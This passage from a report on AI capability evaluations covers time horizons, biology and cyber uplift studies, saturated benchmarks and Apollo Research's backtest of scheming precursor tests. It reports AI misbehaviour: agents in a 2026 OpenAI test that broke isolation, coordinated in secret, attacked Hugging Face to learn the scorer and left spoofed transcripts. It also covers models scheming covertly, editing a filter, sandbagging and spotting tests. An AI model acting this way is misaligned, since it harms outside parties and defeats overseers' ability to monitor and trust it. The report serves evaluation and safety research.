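These ranges assume that the models are independent, but successive models from one company have much in common. They also assume that the researchers chose the test in advance. If researchers try several tests and report the best correlation, that correlation will probably be lower on new models.

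Brown and colleagues were cautious about their findings. Their predictive model gave correct predictions of SWE-bench scores, but its error bars were large, and they called for tests on more models. A prediction with a wide range can easily be correct but still be of little use to a developer deciding whether to continue training.

Even if the correlation held up, it would not establish that the adaptability test gives early warning. If the proxy and SWE-bench scores rise together from one model to the next, the correlation is high but the lead time is zero. To show that adaptability comes first, researchers would have to find models that do well on the proxy but badly on the long task, followed by successors that do well on both. The correlation also would not show that adaptability is a necessary component. Researchers could check this by training a model specifically on adaptability and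 seeing whether its performance on long tasks improved.

SWE-bench is also only an indirect measure of dangerous capabilities, because each task is to fix one problem, which is harmless and short compared with the week-long tasks in METR's newest set. The study supports using cheap tests to decide which models need closer examination. Using them to declare a model safe would require evidence that they predict performance on much longer and more dangerous tasks.

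### From software to dangerous tasks

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In other domains, METR has found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons for economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The growth rate may therefore carry over to a dangerous domain better than the horizon does.

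Other measurements support this. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to unusual machine-learning problems and gave GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, about four times METR's figure. It used language models to estimate how long the tasks would take people, because paying people to do them was too expensive, so some of the difference may come from bad estimates.

A model's time horizon can be far shorter when it cannot write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes under this restriction, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap suggests that long tasks depend heavily on recording intermediate results and returning to them. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models would not reach a horizon of about 30 minutes without written reasoning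 until the end of the decade.

Some of the best evidence on ordinary work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% on checking training runs but only 25% on complex code for running models. An evaluator who knew only an average horizon for research would have underestimated the agents on training-run checks and overestimated them on the complex code.

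The gap is wider at higher reliability. Summarising an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, Faisal wrote that the horizon on real work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolations of METR's trend gave figures 33 times as high for OpenAI's models and 41 times as high for Google's. These ratios are approximate, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general capability index. Naam also discusses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. But METR's own results agree with the finding that agents do worse on real work than on clean test tasks. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of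 relying on an automatic score.

In its November update, METR found the same weakness in tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's designs clearly below its standard, but it now rated Claude Opus 5.5's borderline. Judgment is improving too, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast.

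Dangerous tasks can resemble either kind of work. Exploiting a known software flaw has a clear test of success, so a software horizon is a reasonable guide. It is a poor guide to building a biological weapon, which involves slow laboratory work with ambiguous results. A covert operation may also leave no room to recover from mistakes. A programmer whose code fails can read the error message and try again, but an intruder who triggers an alarm may not get another chance. When an agent can't recover, the simple compounding formula applies again, and its horizon could be much shorter than on software tasks.

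For other harms, the 50% horizon understates the danger because a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. An agent that breaks into a given network only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 100. The task would be well beyond the agent's 50% horizon, so an alarm set at that level would come too late. To set the alarm, evaluators have to decide how many attempts an attacker could make and whether a failed attempt would stop the rest.

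## Expert knowledge and problem solving in biology and cybersecurity

An agent that can work for days without a serious mistake still needs a specialist's knowledge to do a specialist's job. Much of that knowledge is public but scattered across thousands of papers, manuals and forum posts. *Knowledge synthesis* is the ability to combine these facts into a workable plan. Evaluators have tested for it in biology and cybersecurity for several years, long enough to compare early scores with later evidence.

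### Recall, synthesis and hands-on skill

Suppose someone wants to build a wooden boat. Recall is enough for them to know which glue is waterproof. They need synthesis to realise that this glue sets only in a warm room, that their shed will be cold until May and that the engine has to go in before the deck, and to plan the work around those facts. Cutting a plank that fits takes hands-on skill, and neither recall nor synthesis helps with that. Hands-on skill depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people gain by doing something and find hard to write down.

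A model can be good at finding facts but poor at combining them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a biological design task in which models found the data they needed online, even when the instructions did not say what to look for. But they struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. A quiz on the individual facts would not have revealed this weakness.

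In its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) considers whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known biological or chemical weapons. It calls the ability to integrate published information and give the guidance of a typical expert "a necessary condition" for this, so it treats this ability as a "but for" skill. The ability may not be enough on its own, because the user also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

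### How models overtook experts on written tests

UK AISI tested models on more than 280 open-ended biology questions and compared their scores with those of people who had doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 38%. The best models of 2022 scored about 23%, which is 40% lower than the experts' score. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher.

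Models then overtook experts on more practical questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). These comparisons somewhat favor the models. On several of the main tests, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, whereas scientists solving a difficult problem in a laboratory normally have more time and can ask for help.

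Models also raised the scores of people with little knowledge of biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy was still low, at about 17% with models and 5% without.

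Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give. Every task was on paper or on a computer, and people may well miss more of that help in a laboratory.

Developers took the written scores as a warning. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

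### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to practical work. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants. This one had 153, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

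The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled a long laboratory procedure with possible dangerous uses. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

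The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and finished the easiest task about six days sooner. Only the difference in finishing time was statistically significant. The models seem to have helped people make progress without helping more of them reach the end.

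The trial is weaker evidence that models don't help than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two groups. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable benefit, but they make it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chances.

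### Where the help went missing

Most people who followed the subject expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
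|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the work best. Much of their error came from expecting the novices to do well even without AI. A developer could make the same mistake if it relies on experts to judge how much real danger a score on a written test indicates.

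Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions in written tests. A novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work. Poor use of the models may also have contributed, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for advice. But participants who used the models more did no better on the easiest task.

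*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and conversations, complicates the trial's apparent support for the view that a lack of hands-on skill is the main barrier. It examined a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) went on to succeed at the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and only some of those were right. In their last attempts, 27 people in the group with models used a wrong combination and 4 others used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%.

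A lack of hands-on skill therefore hindered people less on this task than it first appeared, and bad advice from the models hindered them more. The 41% is probably an overestimate, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, models of the same generation had beaten experts on written tests. The models could answer well-posed questions but often failed to apply their knowledge to a novice's actual problem.

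### Whether the written scores were a false alarm

The written scores greatly overstated what novices could achieve with the models of mid-2025, but it is too early to call them a false alarm. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If newer models do help novices finish, the scores that passed the expert level in early 2024 will have given more than two years' warning.

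The forecasters expected slow progress. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their record on the first trial is a reason not to rely on these predictions, which they also made before the study of the notebooks.

UK AISI's findings are less reassuring. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices with access to models "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". This is consistent with Hong's trial, in which a few people in each group completed everything. The important number is how many more novices succeed with a model than without one, but UK AISI had not published its detailed results when it reported this finding.

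The written tests seem to have measured one component of the danger fairly well, but many people took them as a measure of all of it. The tests could help rule out the danger only while models still scored lower than experts.

Laboratory trials measure the danger more directly, but they are slow. Hong's trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. Cost is less of an obstacle. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading written tests. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether evaluators are still interpreting the written test results correctly. This approach works best when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once anyone can download the weights.

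Evaluators have also tried to make the cheaper tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built on charts chosen for publication may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Anthropic ran trials with biology graduates for Mythos Preview. Experts praised the model's synthesis of published research but found it weak at coming up with new approaches. It tended to over-engineer its plans and was poor at judging which were feasible. Scientific judgment now seems to be the scarce skill for the more serious danger of novel weapons, and a test of synthesis does not measure it.

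*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience as protection, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the novices without models completed the easiest core task, which gives this view some support. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

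### The cybersecurity record up to April 2026

Hacking tests resemble real attacks much more closely than written questions resemble laboratory work, because a real attacker also works at a computer. UK AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, with expert tasks typically requiring more than ten years of experience. The institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long chain of steps across several machines.

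The table combines figures from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that attacking it would take a person 20 hours.

| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes |
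| Early 2024 | Apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10% |
| Before April 2025 | Expert-level tasks | None completed |
| Mid-2025 | Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Over an hour |
| Late 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | About 50% |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | The Last Ones | Average of 16 steps |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Expert-level tasks | 73% |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | The Last Ones | Average of 22 steps, and all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts |

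Coding scores rose over the same period. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 5% of UK AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cyber ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which would explain why coding and cyber scores rose together.

Open Philanthropy prefers tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general precursors, for example hacking tests to general coding tests. Anthropic's explanation suggests that coding scores were still a reasonable sign that hacking ability would improve. But coding scores did not clearly rise before hacking scores did, so tracking them would have given a developer little or no extra lead time.

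Even the range is easier than many real targets, because it has no defenders and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview at first failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial systems. Within about two months, UK AISI reported that the version Anthropic had given to its partners completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it would have been a mistake to treat the first result as evidence of a missing skill.

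### How much warning the earlier scores gave

The easier tests gave fairly good warning that models were approaching a dangerous level. Models began to complete expert-level tasks in 2025, up to a year before Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated network. Giving partial credit on The Last Ones also helped. Every model before Mythos Preview scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure, but two months before Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average.

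The scores were much less useful for predicting the date. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. Starting from one hour in mid-2025 and doubling exactly every eight months, models would have completed 20-hour tasks half the time by about spring 2028. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed one such task, a cyber range, in three of ten attempts. The comparison is rough, since 30% is less than half, the range is a single task, and UK AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. But a developer that had planned its safeguards for 2028 would have been badly unprepared.

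Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, models would have reached its level around November 2026, so safeguards scheduled for that month would have been about 7 months late.

Anthropic did find the ability before general release, and restricted the model to selected partners who used it to secure their own software. Direct tests of the finished model therefore compensated for the failed forecast, but not for the earlier risk of theft. Anthropic also admitted that, late in its evaluation, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

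### Whether the leap was exaggerated

Some critics argued that Anthropic had overstated the advance, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and was released without catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. First, some of the scores came from an earlier development version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Second, scores on several of the benchmarks were already near the maximum, so a better model could barely score higher.

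Epoch AI also separated two skills an attacker needs: vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack. There is strong evidence of a leap in exploit development, including results on new, harder benchmarks and Anthropic's own finding that Mythos Preview often gained full control of a program where earlier models rarely did.

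The evidence on discovery is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false positives. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

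If earlier models could already find weaknesses, exploit development was probably the skill that limited attackers. Testing discovery alone would then have led evaluators to warn of danger too early, since a model that finds a flaw it cannot exploit is of limited use to an attacker. Evaluators learn most from testing the skill that models still lack, and that skill changes as models improve.

### What a saturated test can still show

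A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the highest attainable mark that further improvement hardly changes their scores. Cybench, which consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions, was saturated by the time of Mythos Preview. Suppose a new model has four times its predecessor's odds of solving each task. If the predecessor solved 13 of the 40, the new model will solve about 26. If the predecessor solved 36, the new model will solve about 39, and a gain of only three tasks could be luck, even though the improvement in odds is the same.

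The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. In ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, agents try to turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working attacks. Its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. A raw score of 60% is therefore 92% of the maximum, but a reader who saw only the raw score would wrongly expect plenty of room for improvement.

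Harder tests can reveal differences between models that saturated tests no longer show. On CyScenarioBench, which requires agents to complete whole operations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 36.7%. Developers need such tests ready before the old ones saturate, or models will improve for a time without any score reflecting it. Anthropic described this problem with Mythos Preview, which saturated many of the company's most objective evaluations. Anthropic had to rely more on noisy trends and on its staff's impressions of the model.

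Evaluators can still use a saturated test to track the models behind the leaders, including open ones that anyone can download and modify. UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in late 2025. Evaluators could also record how much it costs to reach the top score with each model, because a fall in cost would make the ability affordable to more attackers.

A saturated test cannot show how far a leading model is from a target capability. Scores near the ceiling stay flat whether progress has stopped or accelerated, so a developer relying on such a test should treat the missing information as a reason for caution.

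### A dangerous attack during a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. The tests started on July 8 and used tens of thousands of agents running on several models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident (METR, 2026).

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, according to programmer Simon Willison's summary of METR's report. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that their apparent aim was to find out how ExploitGym's scoring program worked.

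An ExploitGym score measures whether an agent can exploit a given flaw inside a test environment, so it would not have shown whether the agent would leave that environment, cooperate with other agents or attack a real company.

The records of such a test may also be unreliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, or falsified. An evaluator who relied only on the transcripts could have been misled about what the agents had done.

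Developers have to decide how securely to contain a hacking test before they know how well the model will do on it, and earlier scores can help. By April, UK AISI had found that another company's model could take over a small simulated network, which was a good reason to assume that the next generation might attack its own test environment. A precursor score is useful for this purpose if it indicates that last year's containment may no longer be enough, even if it can't predict the date of a catastrophe.

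METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and nearly all the data came from the week of July 7 to 13. Redwood Research (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The first signs of coordination therefore appeared in training records about two months before the attack, and benchmark scores would not have shown them.

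## A direct test of precursor scores against later results

Evaluators can check a precursor with a *backtest*, which tries out a prediction method on past data whose outcomes are already known. Apollo Research did this with its own tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It built precursor tests in May 2024 and published tests of scheming itself in December 2024. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports that the precursor tests' power to predict the later results ranged from low to medium, depending on the analysis. The researchers judged this "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions.

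### What the two sets of tests measured

The precursor tests covered two skills that the researchers considered necessary components of scheming: reasoning about oneself, and *theory of mind*, which is reasoning about what others know and believe. The model had to use these skills while working as an agent with tools.

In one self-reasoning task, the model must write an email containing a mild swearword, but a filter garbles the word. To succeed, the model has to notice the filter and remove the word from the filter's list. In one theory-of-mind task, a user asks for help with a gender reveal party. The model has to read the doctor's email to order the right items, then delete the messages that would spoil the surprise.

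Each task had three levels of difficulty. In the easy version of the filter task, the prompt explained the filter and named the file that listed the blocked words. The medium version advised the model to try the phrase first and look for clues, and the hard version gave no hint.

The target tests give a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users want something else. The model is scheming if it covertly pursues its own goal instead of deferring or disagreeing openly. These tests also have three levels of difficulty.

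Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. With 100 runs, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so chance variation between runs was a fairly small problem.

### How evaluators used the precursor scores in 2024

The precursor tests had already supported a safety judgment about GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, includes results from five self-reasoning tasks and four applied theory-of-mind tasks. A model's ability in each group was rated strong if it passed at least half the tasks at the hard level, moderate if it managed this only at the medium level, and weak if only at the easy level. GPT-4o was weak in both groups, and Apollo concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. That conclusion depended on GPT-4o lacking the precursor skills, which were tested with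 what the card called "modest" elicitation.

About a month later, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) rated the new model o1-preview moderate in both groups. Apollo now believed o1-preview could do simple scheming, partly because of another group of tests that combined the two skills and resembled the later target tests.

In December, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gave results from three target tests. GPT-4o schemed in none of them, while o1-preview schemed in 2%, 4% and 26% of runs. The precursor ratings had therefore ranked the two models correctly. But they gave no lead time, because the improvement in the precursors and the first signs of scheming appeared in the same model. The comparison of 22 models was a much more demanding check.

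### Checks on difficulty and general ability

Apollo Research first checked whether harder versions of the tests produced lower scores. From the easy to the medium level, scores on the precursor tests fell as expected in 75.9% of cases and rose in 8.3%. Scores on the scheming tests fell in 55.3% of cases and rose in 7.9%. Scores stayed the same in the remaining cases. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard levels because many models scored zero on both.

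The researchers also compared the results with an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The index had a statistically significant correlation of 0.816 with the precursor tests and a non-significant correlation of 0.412 with the scheming tests. If the calculation included all 22 models, the scheming correlation narrowly missed the roughly 0.42 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with a true correlation for the scheming tests anywhere from roughly zero to 0.71.

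The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. General ability accounted for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores, so the precursor tests were evidently measuring something close to general ability.

### Testing pairs of thresholds

To use a precursor as an alarm, a developer needs one threshold on the precursor test, which sets off the alarm, and another on the target test, which marks the level considered dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls the first an "alert threshold".

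The table shows, for six invented models, how a pair of thresholds produces misses and false alarms. A score of 1 means success in every run, and both thresholds are 0.30.

| Model | Precursor score | Target score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.00 | Correctly no alarm |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | Correctly no alarm |
| C | 0.20 | 0.45 | Miss |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | False alarm |
| E | 0.55 | 0.50 | Correct alarm |
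| F | 0.70 | 0.60 | Correct alarm |

Models C, E and F are dangerous by this standard. The alarm goes off for D, E and F, so it misses C and gives a false alarm for D. Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.20 catches C but adds a false alarm for B, leaving no misses and two false alarms out of five. Raising the danger threshold to 0.85 instead also removes the miss, but only because no model scores that high, so all three alarms are then false.

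Apollo Research paired each of 10 precursor thresholds with each of 10 target thresholds, giving 100 pairs for each level of difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, but often for the same uninformative reason as in the last example. Apollo called one pair, with a precursor threshold of 0.32 and a target threshold of 0.85, almost trivial.

The researchers had hoped to find pairs without misses in which the precursor threshold was at least as high as the target threshold. If the precursor skill develops first, a model that scores 0.30 on the target test should already score more than 0.30 on the precursor test, so an alarm set at 0.30 would already have been triggered. But many pairs with a precursor threshold at least that high had misses. The researchers considered false alarms less serious than misses, but judged the overall error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses.

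The misses also cast doubt on whether the precursor skills are necessary, although at the hard level there is good reason to think the tests were at fault.

### Why only the easy versions helped

The researchers expected models to score higher on the precursor tests than on scheming tests of the same difficulty. Models mostly did so at the easy and medium levels, but not at the hard level. The comparison is weak evidence about which skill comes first, because the two sets of tests have no common scale. For example, Apollo could have raised all the precursor scores by adding hints.

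They then measured how well a straight line through the precursor scores predicted the scheming scores, using R-squared, the share of variation that the line accounts for. R-squared was low for every combination they tried, both within and between levels of difficulty, although when the precursor and scheming tests were equally difficult, prediction was better for easy tests than for medium or hard ones. Even a fairly high R-squared would not guarantee a good alarm. In the invented table it is 57%, yet an alarm set at 0.30 misses a third of the dangerous models.

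Apollo Research also noted that its predictions had the benefit of hindsight. In May 2024, nobody could have known that the easy tests would predict best, because there were no target scores to compare them with.

The hard versions failed because they often depended on one unusual insight. In the filter task without hints, the model has to suspect that something is changing its output, which almost never happens in ordinary use. Even very capable models often did not check and scored zero, the same as weak models, so a developer using the hard tests could have wrongly concluded that a highly capable model was safe.

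The easy version supplies the insight and tests whether the model can carry out the remaining steps. Models differ more gradually in that skill, which probably explains why the easy scores predicted later results somewhat better. A developer could easily choose the hard version by mistake, because a test without hints looks more realistic and rigorous.

### When the target test mixes ability with inclination

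The target tests may be partly at fault. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes *capability*, what a system can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. A scheming score reflects both, because a model that can scheme may still not do so.

Apollo Research had tried to remove the effect of propensity by telling models to pursue their goals very strongly. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* explains why this did not fully work. A score above zero proves that a model can do basic scheming, but a model that scores 0.7 is not necessarily more capable of scheming than one that scores 0.3, because the whole difference could come from propensity.

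OpenAI's results for o1 illustrate the problem. On one target test, the model schemed in 19% of runs when the prompt strongly pressed it to pursue its goal, but in only 6% when the prompt just stated the goal. Its abilities were the same in both cases. Similarly, when Apollo Research compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one, scheming fell by about half in tests without strong pressure but did not change significantly in tests with it. Training had probably made the model less inclined to scheme rather than halving its ability to do so.

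More capable models schemed more on average, but some schemed significantly less on particular tasks. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also schemed less than the earlier o1 on these tests. Measures of ability could not have predicted that decline.

Scheming scores reflect both ability and propensity, which limits how well any precursor can predict them. If half the variation in scores came from propensity unrelated to ability, a perfect measure of ability would have an R-squared of at most 50%. Scoring errors lower the limit further. The forum post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns that cheap automatic measures of scheming contain errors that do not average out and that people find only by reading the transcripts.

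Evaluators could instead measure propensity separately. The standard statistical model of a capability test is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a is how sharply success depends on the difference. More ability always makes success more likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that propensities are different, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The paper therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is most likely within a middle band.

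Capability and propensity together gave better predictions than either alone. But the study tested mild propensities, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and used prompts to strengthen or weaken them. A tendency to scheme is much harder to measure, particularly in a model that recognises that it is being tested.

### How much weight the backtest can bear

Apollo Research called the study a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and advised against drawing broad conclusions from it. The study used a small set of tasks, and the 22 models were not fully independent of each other.

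The study is also limited because it compares models with each other and does not follow them over time. Suppose models D and E in the invented table are successive models from one company. The alarm for D then came one generation before the danger appeared in E. A developer wants that warning, but it appears in the table as a false alarm. A precursor that does come first will therefore look worse in this kind of comparison, with more false alarms and a lower R-squared. The misses are harder to explain this way, because those models were already scheming when their precursor scores were still low.

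The backtest is strongest as evidence against relying on untested thresholds. Specialists designed plausible precursor tests for a danger they knew well, but even with hindsight they could not find thresholds reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. This doesn't show that precursors fail in general, since scores on the adaptability test described earlier closely tracked those on SWE-bench. Precursor scores may work better for targets such as software repair, where a model has little incentive to underperform, than for scheming, which depends heavily on whether a model tends to act on its abilities.

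### Measuring the target directly

Apollo Research recommends that evaluators try to build a direct test of the target capability before settling for a precursor. A direct test removes the need to show that one skill predicts another. Apollo's own work moved in this direction. It reports that it assessed OpenAI's models for self-awareness and theory of mind in August and September 2024, then tested for scheming from December 2024 and later for sabotage.

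The main objection is that a direct test cannot give early warning of something no model can yet do. GPT-4o scored zero on the three target tests, which did not show whether the next model would scheme in 2% of runs or 26%. Pistillo and Stix want precursors to serve as "early warning shots" for this reason, but that works only if a precursor's score rises before the dangerous capability appears, and the scores on Apollo's tests did not reliably do so.

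Evaluators can sometimes avoid the choice by making easier versions of the target test. This worked reasonably well for hacking but is less suitable for scheming, because the hints that make Apollo's scheming tests easier also press the model harder to pursue its goal. A higher score may therefore just mean that the model is following instructions.

Direct tests of scheming may also be easier for a model to recognise. Models noticed implausible file sizes and dates in Apollo Research's scenarios, and Apollo had to change the set-up several times. In September 2025, Apollo found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strategically underperforming. A precursor task about planning a party looks more like ordinary office work, so a model may be less likely to suspect a test. This is a good reason to keep some precursor tests even when a direct test exists.

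### Later backtests by other evaluators

Other researchers have since run larger backtests, though of different methods. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by a team from LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutions, tested whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts its ability on harder ones. For each half-year, the researchers counted a problem as easy if the previous half-year's three best models all solved it. They then had another AI model compare pairs of correct solutions to these easy problems, and used the comparisons to estimate how well each new model would do on the remaining problems.

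Across 16 new models, the method's average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed each new model was only as able as the average reference model, though that baseline is easy to beat when models are improving quickly. The method worked consistently in coding and cybersecurity, but the researchers could test only two periods there. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, when models changed the most, so a developer relying on it would have had the least warning then.

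The method depends on access to a model's written reasoning. Without it, the prediction error was between three and four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Outside evaluators often cannot see the full reasoning of closed models, so they may get much worse predictions than the study suggests.

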